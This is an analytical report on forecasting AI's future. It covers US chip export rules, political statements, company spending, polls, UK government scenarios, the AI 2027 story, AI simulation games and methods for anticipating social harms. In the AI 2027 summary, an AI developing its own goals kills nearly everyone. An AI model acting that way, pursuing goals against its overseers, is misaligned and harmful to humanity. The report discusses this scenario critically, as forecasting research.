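The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but has repeatedly changed how strict the restrictions are. In November 2025 the White House blocked the B30A, which Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market, according to The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia's downsized AI chip*. A month later President Trump allowed sales of another powerful Nvidia chip, the H200. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved licence applications for certain chips from presumed refusal to case-by-case review.

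On 16 November 2026 the bureau tightened the controls again. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* explains that earlier rules mainly concerned where chips went, while the new one also covers who uses their computing power. Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to any data centre in the world that will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100 chips. With 750 H100s, Meta would have needed more than four years to train Llama 3.1 405B. A Chinese company that stays under the limit can still run experiments and small services, but it can't train a large model in a reasonable time.

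The rule could therefore slow large training runs by Chinese companies. Before it took effect, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that rented overseas computing could make up a quarter of China's AI capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (2026).

Earlier chip controls mostly moved the work elsewhere. Mint's *Chinese AI firms use foreign data centres for chips* describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025 with 80 terabytes of training data on 60 hard drives. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there. The engineers had spent more than eight weeks preparing because major changes would be hard to make once the data had left China. Renting abroad let the company train its model but made trial and error harder.

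The controls also give Chinese companies a reason to develop their own chips. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that worry about this helped persuade American officials to allow H200 exports. A company short of chips also has more to gain from algorithms that need less computation. The controls can therefore slow the largest Chinese training runs for a few years while speeding up work on Chinese hardware and efficient methods.

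How much the new rule slows anyone depends on enforcement, as the policy researcher Ryan Fedasiuk points out in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*. Chinese companies can still lease data centres inside the US, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions*. Fedasiuk says the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand, one of five countries that now face extra licensing requirements. A long delay to Moonshot's next large model would suggest that the rule is working, though ordinary technical trouble could also cause one.

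### The president's statements

Horizon scanners often treat a leader's statements as early signs of policy. Scanners who relied on President Trump's remarks on AI between September and November 2026 would have drawn several different conclusions about where policy was heading.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress in AI. The next day Trump said "we can put guardrails" on AI but blamed "negative forces" for the warnings, WYSO reports. A day later he called the idea that AI would destroy the world a hoax, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* (2026). On 4 October he set up a task force to look at the risks as well as the opportunities. In early November he told CBS "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the US far behind China, according to The Indian Express's *US President Donald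 Trump says AI risks can be managed*. On 19 November, in Shenzhen, he spoke against regulation again.

He had already mentioned guardrails the day before the "hoax" posts, so his remarks don't fit a pattern of gradual softening and then reversal. Reporters also disagreed about his words in Shenzhen. Hindustan Times' *AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled* quotes him as opposing "robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) has "globalist regulation". Opposing "robust regulation" could rule out strict American laws, while opposing "globalist regulation" could rule out only international ones.

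Three days before that speech, his administration had issued the new chip rule. Official actions are a better indicator than speeches, and some have set dates. According to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*, the task force's report is due within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. The Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, so scanners can watch which AI bills reach a vote.

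If the federal government does not intervene, companies decide when to train and release models, which favours whatever gets a product out fastest. Compulsory testing would probably delay releases more than training. It might also redirect research towards models whose intermediate steps people can read, since they would pass tests more easily.

### Money, computing power and open models

Company filings are firmer evidence. In November 2026 Fortune reported that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up 47 per cent from the second quarter. If that growth rate continued, total revenue over the following quarters would reach $895 billion in about two years. At 10 per cent a quarter, it would take nearly five years. Growth had already slowed from 144 per cent in the second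 quarter, so a further slowdown is plausible.

These commitments speed up AI research that depends on enormous amounts of computation. A company that has to pay for chips loses money if they sit idle, so it has good reason to train larger models and run more agents. Work on methods that need few chips may get less attention. But a company in trouble may renegotiate its commitments or fail to pay, so scanners should compare the commitments with revenue every quarter and check whether the data centres open.

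Computing power is also concentrated in very few countries. The Indian Express reports figures from a United Nations scientific panel on the 500 largest known AI computing clusters and on the notable models of 2025:

| | Share of computing power | Notable models | Share of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 59 | 55% |
| China | 15% | 35 | 33% |
| Rest of the world | 10% | 13 | 12% |

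China produced about three times as many notable models as the US for each unit of computing power. This doesn't prove that Chinese researchers were three times as efficient, because a notable model can be small and Chinese companies also use servers abroad. If China rented a quarter of its computing power overseas, its real share of computing power would be about 20 per cent. Even so, notable models are clearly less concentrated than computing power.

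Because computing power is concentrated in a few countries, their governments are unusually important. A US government decision can directly affect three-quarters of the computing power in these clusters, and US export rules can affect more. Researchers elsewhere can't afford the largest training runs, so they have a reason to work on smaller models or adapt existing ones.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make that second choice easier. Business Standard describes Kimi K3, released in July 2026, as a major step towards closing the gap with the best American models. A company with few chips can build on such a model without paying for the original training, so new uses spread faster.

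Competition from free models could either slow the leading American companies or speed them up. It limits what they can charge, which leaves less money for training, but it also pushes them to release better models sooner. American policymakers have discussed restricting Chinese models, which would reduce that competition in the US. A useful indicator is how many months an open-weight model takes to match the best closed model on the same test.

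### Local votes and opinion polls

On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in almost every local ballot measure on the subject. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reports that people in both parties worry about farmland, water and electricity bills.

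These 41 places aren't a random sample, because somebody had to organise each vote. But opposition extends beyond them. In an August survey cited in The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* (2026), 75 per cent of Americans opposed data centres in their own communities.

People who oppose a data centre next door may not mind one in the next county, so the votes will probably move more construction than they prevent. Each refusal delays the developer, who has to find new land and a new power connection. If large sites become hard to get, developers will have more reason to train models across several smaller ones, or abroad. The table above uses gigawatts because a count of lost votes doesn't show whether a project was cancelled or moved 50 kilometres.

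YouGov, a British polling company, asks people to choose up to three causes of human extinction that they think are most likely. In September 2026 one in three Britons named AI, up from 15 per cent a year earlier, according to The National. Nuclear war, at 58 per cent, and climate change, at 43 per cent, still ranked higher.

YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial…* (2023) found that the share of people naming AI as a likely cause of human extinction rose from 7 to 17 per cent in 15 months. The question didn't measure how likely people thought extinction was, and they had become no more likely to expect it. They may only have changed their minds about the most plausible cause.

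Public support for regulating AI doesn't seem to have depended on the autumn's warnings about the technology. In May 2026, two-thirds of the British public already wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development, according to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*. In September, 69 per cent told the polling firm Opinium that they wanted more regulation, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. The wording differed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

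Almost one in four people in the Opinium poll also said the warnings had made them use AI less or give it up. Yet YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found in October that half of Britons still used it every week. Reports of changed behaviour are weak evidence unless usage data confirm them.

British opinion has little direct influence over companies in California. It could matter through diplomacy, since Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and its prime minister has promised to make AI cooperation central to the programme. American opinion can influence policy more directly, but it now divides along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals after 2023 and stayed at about 45 per cent among conservatives. The effect of American opinion on AI will therefore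 depend a good deal on who holds office.

### Why hardware is easier to project

Political, industrial and public forces react to forecasts, sometimes within days. After Amodei's warning in September, the heads of OpenAI and xAI publicly agreed with him, and OpenAI put off its stock-market listing until at least 2027. The Straits Times' *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe* (2026) reports that AI shares fell around the world two days later. The president's "hoax" posts came the same day. These responses to a predicted danger changed the money and political support available for AI.

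Hardware forecasts can be partly self-fulfilling, but political forecasts can also be self-defeating. If analysts predict that towns will block half of all planned data centres, developers might offer residents cheaper electricity, which would reduce objections, or rush their applications through, which would increase them. Forecasters can't correct for the reaction unless they know which effect it will have.

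Single decisions can also override a trend. A scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, broke on 8 November 2026. Nvidia's chief executive resigned on 12 November, and the new chip rule came out on 16 November. Fedasiuk thinks the scandal had a major effect on the government's willingness to act. An analyst who had followed chip policy closely all year, including the looser licences in January, could not have foreseen the date, but could have seen that the rule was possible because members of Congress had long considered something similar.

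The data series are short as well. YouGov's figures for AI as a likely cause of extinction were 5 per cent in 2016, 7 per cent in 2022, 17 per cent in 2023, 15 per cent in 2025 and about 33 per cent in 2026. In 2025 the number might reasonably have seemed to have levelled off. News can also move opinion quickly. On the same question, the share naming nuclear war rose from 43 to 61 per cent after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and it was still 58 per cent in 2026. A sudden jump in a poll can last, so scanners shouldn't dismiss one as a passing reaction to the headlines.

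### Do money and chips explain most of it?

A sceptic could reply that politics and public opinion get a lot of attention but have little effect on the pace of AI. Training computation has kept growing roughly fivefold a year since 2020. During that time the US introduced chip controls, changed presidents, wrote a major export rule that it never enforced and reversed its policy on particular chips. If these forces mattered much, the growth rate should have changed. Chinese companies also kept releasing strong models under the controls. On this view, forecasters mostly need to know how much money is available and how many chips factories can make.

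A presidential speech probably won't change the total amount of computing power over the next year or two, because companies have already ordered the chips and started the buildings. But that total may not show large shifts in who has the computing power, where it is and which methods they use. For example, a global chip count would be the same if the engineers who carried hard drives to Malaysia had stayed in Beijing.

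Money also depends on the other forces. On 5 November 2026, two days after the American elections, the Nasdaq share index dropped 5.5 per cent, its steepest one-day fall since April 2025. Vesti.bg's *Тръмп е готов да работи с демократите по предпазни мерки*, citing Reuters, links the fall to investors' fears that the Democrats' victory would bring tighter regulation and slow the building of data centres. A single day's trading can't prove the cause, but investors evidently pay attention to politics, and companies that rely on borrowed money need them to stay confident.

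The past few years also can't show what strict limits would do, because the US has never imposed them on its own developers. A scanner could test the sceptic's view by recording now how much computing power current orders and construction plans should produce by the end of 2028. If the actual total is close to that figure despite local votes, new laws and public fear, money and chips were enough to predict it.

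## Scenarios and simulation games

Scenario writers combine the possible outcomes of several critical uncertainties into a few coherent futures, and officials then test their plans in each one. Scenarios can explore what happens if chip controls, public distrust and mass job losses all arrive together, whereas an importance-uncertainty grid only shows officials which forces to worry about. In a simulation game, players act as governments and companies, and their decisions create the future.

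### From 32 futures to five

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) was the UK's first set. GO-Science wrote it in 2023 with advice from more than 70 experts, and worked quickly because the scenarios had to be ready for that year's AI Safety Summit. The method had five steps:

1. The team listed 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five critical ones: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation.
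2. For each, it described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. For access, either a few large companies control AI or many start-ups and open-source groups do.
3. Two outcomes for each of five uncertainties give 2⁵, or 32, combinations. The team compared every outcome with every other and dropped the combinations that made no sense, which left 13.
4. Experts voted for the five they found most varied and interesting.
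5. The team wrote a full story for each and put back the detail that the two extremes had left out.

The third step is a simple form of morphological analysis, a way of working through the combinations of many factors. Suppose the experts decide that AI of low capability could never be in very wide use. That pair fixes two of the five uncertainties and leaves three free, so ruling it out removes 2³, or 8, of the 32 combinations and leaves 24. If the experts also reject poor safety alongside strong global cooperation, that pair appears in eight combinations, two of which have already been removed, so 18 remain. Each judgement of this kind removes at most eight combinations, so cutting 32 to 13 takes at least three.

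Comparing pairs is easier than judging whole futures, especially with a longer list. Ten uncertainties would produce 1,024 combinations but only 180 pairs of outcomes. But wrongly ruling out one pair removes a quarter of all possible futures before anyone has written a scenario. The first judgement in the example is questionable, since many people rely on tools that make mistakes.

The vote also left a gap, because none of the five chosen scenarios scored above 3 out of 5 for global cooperation. An official therefore could not use them to see how a policy would work if countries cooperated closely. GO-Science deliberately left out pleasant futures because most of its experts thought a good outcome would require government action, and the scenarios contain no new action by the UK government so that officials can add their own.

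### What changed in 2026

In June 2026 the Government Office for Science published a new set, written with the AI Security Institute and the UK's technology department. It separated job losses from the use of AI, because a country can use AI widely and still keep most people in work. That made six critical uncertainties. The five scenarios follow three possible courses for AI capability:

| Scenario | AI progress | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
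|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Slows | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Accelerates | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores run from 1 to 5 and cover the range that GO-Science considered plausible for 2030, so a 1 for capability still means better AI than in mid-2026. The scores are rough; for example, Slow Burn scores 3 for access in its own description and 2 in an annex.

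GO-Science added a new scenario, Augmented Growth, to balance risks with opportunities. In it, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but people stay involved in most tasks and the economy booms. The scenario also fills the gap in cooperation.

The other changes mostly correct the first set. "AI Disappoints" became "Slow Burn" because companies would keep finding new uses for existing systems even if progress slowed. In the 2023 scenario about mass job losses, use of AI scored only 3. GO-Science raised the score to 5 in the new version, "Transformation Economy", because so many jobs would disappear only if many firms adopted AI. The original check on pairs could not have caught the mistake, because the "use" category included job losses.

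The update weakened the 2023 set by merging "Unpredictable Advanced AI", which scored 5 for capability and 2 for use, into "Take-Off", where adoption scores 4. GO-Science generally assumes that more capable AI will be more widely used, but warns that laws, costs or distrust could prevent this. The set no longer includes a scenario in which they do. A hospital planner who wants to explore what happens if doctors refuse to use excellent diagnostic software now has to write that scenario themselves.

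GO-Science's lowest capability score may also be too low already, at least for mathematics. It describes AI that supports discoveries but cannot make breakthroughs on its own, and the recent AI proofs of major conjectures go beyond that.

### One policy in two futures

To stress-test a policy, officials imagine carrying it out in each scenario and look for the point where it fails. Suppose the government offers a year of retraining to office workers who lose their jobs to AI. Income tax funds 100,000 places a year. The table compares two scenarios with the same level of AI capability. The applicant numbers are invented, and the rest follows GO-Science's descriptions.

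| | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants each year | 80,000 | 500,000 |
| Jobs to train for | Many new ones in running and checking AI | Half of those replaced find no new work |
| Income tax receipts | Healthy, because wages rise | Falling, because fewer people earn wages |

The policy works in Augmented Growth. In Transformation Economy it has too few places, too few jobs at the end of the course, and a source of money that shrinks just when more people need help. Officials could let the number of places rise automatically with unemployment and fund the policy from a different tax. Both changes would do little harm in Augmented Growth, so they are worth making now. The shortage of jobs is harder to fix because training courses can't create jobs, so the government would need a separate plan for people who stay out of work.

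The test also identifies warning signs to watch for. In GO-Science's Transformation Economy scenario, entry-level hiring collapses, so a sharp fall in vacancies for junior office staff would be a reason to enlarge the scheme early.

**Backcasting** starts from the future that officials want and works backwards to the present. Say the goal is that by the end of 2030, four in five people who lose a job to AI find another within a year. The plan might run as follows:

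- **2029:** colleges can teach 300,000 people a year.
- **2028:** colleges have hired the teachers, and employers have agreed which qualifications they will accept.
- **2027:** Parliament has approved the money, and the statistics office counts AI-related job losses every quarter.
- **Now:** one department takes responsibility for the plan.

GO-Science asks officials to separate what they control, such as funding, from what they can only influence, such as employers. The resulting road-map also needs a stress test. In Transformation Economy, large and sudden job losses begin in 2029, the year the colleges reach full size, so even a one-year delay would leave hundreds of thousands of people waiting.

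Departments can also adapt the scenarios. The Department of Health and Social Care turned "cooperation" into a more practical question for the health service, whether the UK should build its own AI or buy it. It also assumed that AI would be highly capable and used only the three scenarios where progress continues or accelerates. This focuses the exercise on the greatest upheaval, but it cannot reveal which plans would fail if AI fell short. For example, a hospital that stopped training radiologists in 2027 would face a serious shortage of them in the Slow Burn scenario.

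### One story or many

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, published five scenarios in *Advanced AI Possible Futures* in July 2025. It distinguishes them by two variables, how fast AI progresses and whether one dominant developer or many competitors control it. Each scenario splits into two paths, making ten endings. CFG admits that it has not defined the two variables precisely and that each scenario's position on them is approximate.

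Two variables are easier to remember than six, and the splits draw attention to the moments when a different decision could still change the outcome. But the writers have to decide everything else, such as what happens to jobs and security, within each story, so a reader can't change just one of those by adjusting a score.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is a single story with dates, and its stated goal is "predictive accuracy". In the story, AI automates programming at a fictional American company in early 2027, and China steals the company's model. AI then speeds up AI research so much that within about a year it surpasses people at every mental task. In one ending, the company races ahead and its AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design.

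The team wrote the story one period at a time until it reached an ending, then threw the draft away and did it again. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It also published separate forecasts of computing power, timing, security, AI's goals and the speed of its self-improvement. The blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more readable, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that this research makes the scenario more than a "cool story".

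That is only partly true. Eli Lifland, another of the writers, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that the team forecast computing power early and used that forecast directly in the story. The forecasts of timing and self-improvement came later. They helped the team space out some milestones, but moving the whole story by a year would have taken too much work, so the team used them mainly to explain what it already thought. Readers should therefore not treat 2027 as the output of a model.

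The team considered 2027 the single most likely year, but its median forecasts were later. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5 per cent chance to 2026, 16 per cent to 2027, 13 per cent to 2028, 10 per cent to 2029 and 8 per cent to 2030. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total first passes 50 per cent.

A storyteller who wants to be accurate also cannot just choose the most likely event at every step. Lifland gives the example of a 3 per cent chance each month that some extraordinary event happens. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include one, but the chance of at least one in five years is 1 − 0.97⁶⁰, or 84 per cent. A story with no surprises is therefore unlikely, and Lifland thinks the team should perhaps have included more surprises.

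Writing the scenario also exposed a political difficulty that separate forecasts might have missed. The team tried to write a good ending in which solving the safety problem took much longer than a few months, but could not make the international politics believable. This gives diplomats a problem to work on, though it doesn't prove that a long slowdown is impossible. The team's next project, *AI 2040: Plan A*, took up that problem and includes an agreement between the US and China to slow AI development. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe it as a proposal, not a prediction, which makes it closer to backcasting.

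### Playing the future

Someone who writes a scenario alone decides what every government and company will do, whereas in a simulation game different players make those decisions, keep secrets and obstruct each other. The best-documented game about AI is Intelligence Rising, a project connected with the Leverhulme Centre. It grew out of a free-form role-play in 2017, and its designers had run 30 events by the time they described an early version in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019).

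Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, explain how a session works. Players form four teams, usually of two or three people each. Two teams play the US and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. A turn covers about two years:

1. Each team chooses up to two actions and describes them in its own words, for example "recruit researchers abroad" or "hack Alphabet". It can keep them secret.
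2. Each team also divides its research effort between projects on a technology tree, a simple road-map with four levels. The top level is AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did.
3. The facilitator works out all the results at once, using dice and each team's budget and its military, cyber and diplomatic strength.
4. New AI products create problems, such as disinformation or unemployment, that players can try to solve. Unsolved problems lower a score for global stability.

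When a team deploys top-level AI, a dice roll helps decide whether it is safe. Several teams often reach that level on the final turn, and each rolls separately. If each has a 70 per cent chance of building a safe system, the chance that two systems are both safe is 49 per cent.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues analysed 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, nearly 200 hours in total, and found twelve recurring patterns. Espionage was among the most common. Teams stole AI models or research secrets so often that players who had led for the whole game could lose everything near the end. Company teams told governments how important safety was and then neglected it in private. In quite a few games, the side losing the race attacked the side winning it. Fighting over Taiwan cut the supply of chips, which slowed AI but did not stop it.

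Global stability typically fell from 7 out of 10 at the start to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. Agreements to slow down were rare, and when the facilitator asked each team in secret whether it would comply, usually at least one cheated. Games went better when governments cooperated, or when players paused development before reaching top-level AI. But no team that had top-level AI ever delayed deployment over safety, even though the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game.

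Some of these results come from the game's rules. The designers built the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early, so it is no surprise that governments fell behind. A game also has a last turn, after which a broken promise has no consequences, while real governments have to keep dealing with each other. That could explain some of the cheating and much of the rush at the end.

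Players' unprompted behaviour is more informative. For example, the Chinese government and company teams tended to sit together and plan as one, though the facilitators had introduced them as separate teams. Even this mainly shows how the players imagined China, because they were mostly young, educated people from Europe and North America, and many already worked on AI or were training to. The same caution applies to the finding that China behaved more consistently than the US.

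The findings came from the memories of three facilitators, who had also designed the game and helped write the paper. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these limitations and would like other teams to run similar games. For now, the twelve patterns are useful for deciding what to plan for, but they are poor evidence of how often those patterns would occur.

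The AI Futures Project has run its own exercise more than 30 times. Its *About Us* page describes a four-hour session for 8 to 14 people. The session starts in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* story, when an American company has AI that programs better than any person and China has stolen it. Most sessions end with AI that far surpasses people. Cyberattacks always occur, players sometimes invade Taiwan, and a few sessions have ended in world war.

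Most sessions finish at the end of the race, but this is weak evidence about whether the real world will, because the players start so close to it. The exercises and the story also don't independently support each other, because the team used exercises to write the story and now starts the exercises from it. But the frequent thefts and cyberattacks in both games are a good reason for companies to rehearse what they would do if somebody stole their best model.

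Players can also point out what the designers missed. Computing power became so contentious in Intelligence Rising that one participant asked for separate rules for it, and the designers added them.

### Do vivid stories mislead?

Each detail added to a scenario makes it less likely to come true. If a scenario needs five independent things to happen and each has a 70 per cent chance, the scenario has a 17 per cent chance. Yet readers tend to find a more detailed scenario more likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in the 1980s with professional forecasters. One group judged the chance that the US and the Soviet Union would break off relations, and another judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two would break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, though its event was a special case of the first group's.

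Lifland accepts the trade-off. He recalls that the team gave the particular goals the AI develops in *AI 2027* perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance, but he thinks a specific guess gives people something to argue with. He says one reason for writing a scenario was that it feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. Critics see this effect as the danger. In an interview with Jasmine Sun, Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, answered the charge that *AI 2027* is "just sci-fi" by saying that most fiction is written to entertain or to prove a point, while he was trying to forecast what would happen. But his intention doesn't change how the story affects its readers.

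Scenarios are usually defended as a way to test plans rather than predict the future. GO-Science can fairly use this defence because it offers five futures without assigning them probabilities. *AI 2027*, however, was intended as a forecast, so it should be judged by whether its dated claims come true.

Readers of the British scenarios may treat them as predictions. In 2023 the research company Thinks showed the first set to 32 members of the public in three places, each of whom attended two workshops. The organisers told them that the scenarios were gloomy by design, because they left out any new regulation. Participants still regarded the scenario about job losses as inevitable, and some thought "Unpredictable Advanced AI" was already starting to happen. They put safety ahead of capability and liked "AI Disappoints" best. They also found risks easier to picture than benefits, which GO-Science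 thinks was partly due to the scenarios.

Participants had expressed more worry than excitement before they read the scenarios, so the scenarios weren't the only cause of their worry. All 32 saw the same material, so the workshops cannot show how much it changed anyone's mind. An organiser could measure this by asking people to estimate the probability of an outcome before and after they read a scenario. If the estimate rises although the scenario contains no new evidence, the storytelling probably caused the increase.

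Leaving out probabilities also makes it harder for officials to decide which scenarios to prepare for. Preparing the retraining scheme for Transformation Economy is worth the cost only if that future is likely enough. An official who has only the scenario has to guess how likely it is, probably just after reading a vivid description of mass unemployment, which could distort the guess. A forecasting panel such as LEAP would be a better source, because its members can estimate the chance of mass unemployment without reading the scenario first.

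## Working out social consequences, and what decision-makers did with them

A forecasting panel can estimate how likely mass unemployment is, but someone has to think of an AI advance's less obvious social consequences before a panel can estimate their likelihood. Foresight groups usually do this by following chains of consequences from the advance. Finding out whether anyone acted on the results is harder, because officials and companies usually have several reasons for a decision.

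### The consequences of a cheap fake voice

In the Futures Wheel, a common technique, a group writes the advance in the middle of a page and asks, "If this occurs, what happens next?" The answers are first-order consequences and form a ring around the advance. The group then asks the same question about each answer to get second-order consequences, and again to get third-order ones. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) uses the technique partly because it needs no expert knowledge.

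The table shows part of a wheel for software that can copy anyone's voice from a short recording for a few cents.

| First-order | Second-order | Third-order |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals can imitate a relative or a boss on the phone | Far more people get fraudulent calls | People ignore unknown numbers, so clinics can't reach patients |
| A familiar voice no longer proves who is calling | Banks stop using voices to identify customers | Some blind customers find telephone banking harder |
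| Anyone can fake a recording of a politician | Voters hear false statements just before an election | Politicians dismiss genuine recordings as fakes |
| Publishers can make audiobooks without a narrator | Narrators lose work | Small languages get audiobooks that nobody would have paid to record |

Most people would think of the effects in the first column within minutes. The third column includes effects on people who have never used the software, some of which come from attempts to solve an earlier problem. For example, a bank that protects its customers by dropping voice checks makes life harder for some of them.

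A wheel doesn't show how large an effect will be. Suppose a gang makes 10,000 calls a day, and one call in 2,000 succeeds and brings in $3,000. The gang takes in $15,000 a day. If human callers cost $3 a call, it spends $30,000 and loses money. If software makes the calls for 10 cents each, it spends $1,000 and makes a $14,000 profit. The fraud has become profitable even though the voices are no more convincing. A group that considers only what a technology can do would miss this.

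Each step in a chain of consequences might also not happen. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that voice fraud rises sharply, a 50 per cent chance that banks then drop voice checks, and a 50 per cent chance that this makes telephone banking much harder for some customers. The whole chain has a 20 per cent chance. But banks might also drop voice checks because a regulator tells them to, so the probability of the final effect is higher than 20 per cent.

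Parts of this wheel have already come true. In 2019 criminals used a synthetic voice to trick the head of a British energy firm into transferring €220,000. In January 2024 thousands of voters in New Hampshire got a call that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Less than three weeks later, the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing law on automated calls covered AI-generated voices. The commission had opened an inquiry into the subject the previous November, so the call probably sped up a decision it was already considering.

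A group can also start from a fault in a system. *ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025) uses an "ethical matrix", a table with a row for each group of people and a column for each kind of bias. For example, if hiring software learned mainly from men's CVs, the column for that bias might list lost jobs in the applicants' row and good candidates they never saw in the recruiters' row. An empty cell may mean that nobody has yet considered how that bias affects that group.

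Tantalaki and colleagues asked people and a language model to judge short stories about biased systems in medical diagnosis and hiring. The harms they linked to a bias depended on the setting. These judgements are useful for deciding where to look for harm, but they don't show that any harm occurs.

### What AI researchers foresaw

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its possible effects on society, both good and bad. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average length was 169 words, and the longest statement, in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, was 4,337 words. About 10 per cent of all papers, and 25 per cent of theoretical ones, effectively opted out, for example by calling the question "not applicable".

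For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos read a random sample of 300 of these statements and counted how many covered each topic.

| Subject | Share of statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
| Privacy | 19% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Jobs and working life | 6% |
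| Media, especially misinformation | 6% |

Efficiency and robustness are mainly technical merits, and the researchers who mentioned them did not always explain how society would benefit. Only about 10 per cent of statements included a timeframe for possible effects, and it was rarely more specific than "immediate" or "long-term".

Jobs and misinformation were near the bottom of the list, yet generative AI made both major public worries within three years. The researchers may still have been aware of these effects, because the conference asked about the effects of each paper, and job losses come from thousands of papers together. A researcher who developed a slightly faster training method could honestly leave them out. Organisers who want to find such effects should also ask about a whole line of research.

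Researchers also had reasons to play down harm, since they were writing for the people who would judge their papers. Ashurst and colleagues found 4.6 synonyms of "positive" per statement and 3.6 of "negative". This is weak evidence, because both words have technical meanings in machine learning. Nanayakkara and colleagues provide better evidence because they read the statements. They found that some listed only benefits, and others added one brief warning near the end.

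The papers' authors also worked in a narrow range of places. Two-thirds of the papers had at least one author at a North American institution, and only three had an author at an African one.

The statements probably changed little of the research they described, because much of the work was already well advanced when the conference announced the rule. The accompanying ethics review had a clearer effect. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that the organisers sent 13 papers to ethics advisers, then rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data. The review plainly caused these decisions, but it affected 11 of more than 9,000 submissions.

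In 2021 the organisers replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that includes a question about whether the paper discusses possible harm. Researchers had asked them for more guidance and flexibility.

### What people outside research foresaw

For *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) asked people in the European Union to write a story of about 300 words, set five years ahead, in which generative AI harms the news. They removed stories that were off topic or probably written by a chatbot. The remaining 119 came from 35 news consumers, 41 content creators such as journalists and copywriters, and 43 information technology workers. Someone in information technology may know little about AI, so this isn't quite a comparison of the public with experts.

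All three groups foresaw job losses, political manipulation and a more divided society. Consumers wrote more about personal well-being and whether they could trust the news. Content creators described the decline of journalism in the most detail, and technology workers were the most concerned with security. Some Polish participants linked AI disinformation to Russia's war in Ukraine, a connection that someone living farther from the war might not have made.

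Kieslich and colleagues also asked whether requiring labels on AI-generated material would help. Among content creators, 29 per cent thought it would achieve nothing, compared with 18 per cent of technology workers and 15 per cent of consumers. Content creators might have to apply the labels themselves, so officials should find out why they doubt the labels would work. Some respondents expected readers to get used to labels, as smokers do to warnings on cigarette packets.

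None of the 119 stories mentioned AI's environmental harms, which specialists often list. The instructions had directed people towards the news, so the omission may be due more to the task than to ignorance. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), participants often raised environmental risks, a result earlier research had not found. Wider publicity about data centres or differences in the questions could explain the change.

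The 2026 study also tested how much the story affects the risks people see. Participants saw very different risks in two scenarios that involved the same fault, a failure of common sense. In another scenario, someone cooks for a friend with a nut allergy. One participant who had used AI for recipes wouldn't use it in that situation because a mistake could be "life and death". An organiser who illustrates each fault with just one story will therefore get an incomplete list of harms.

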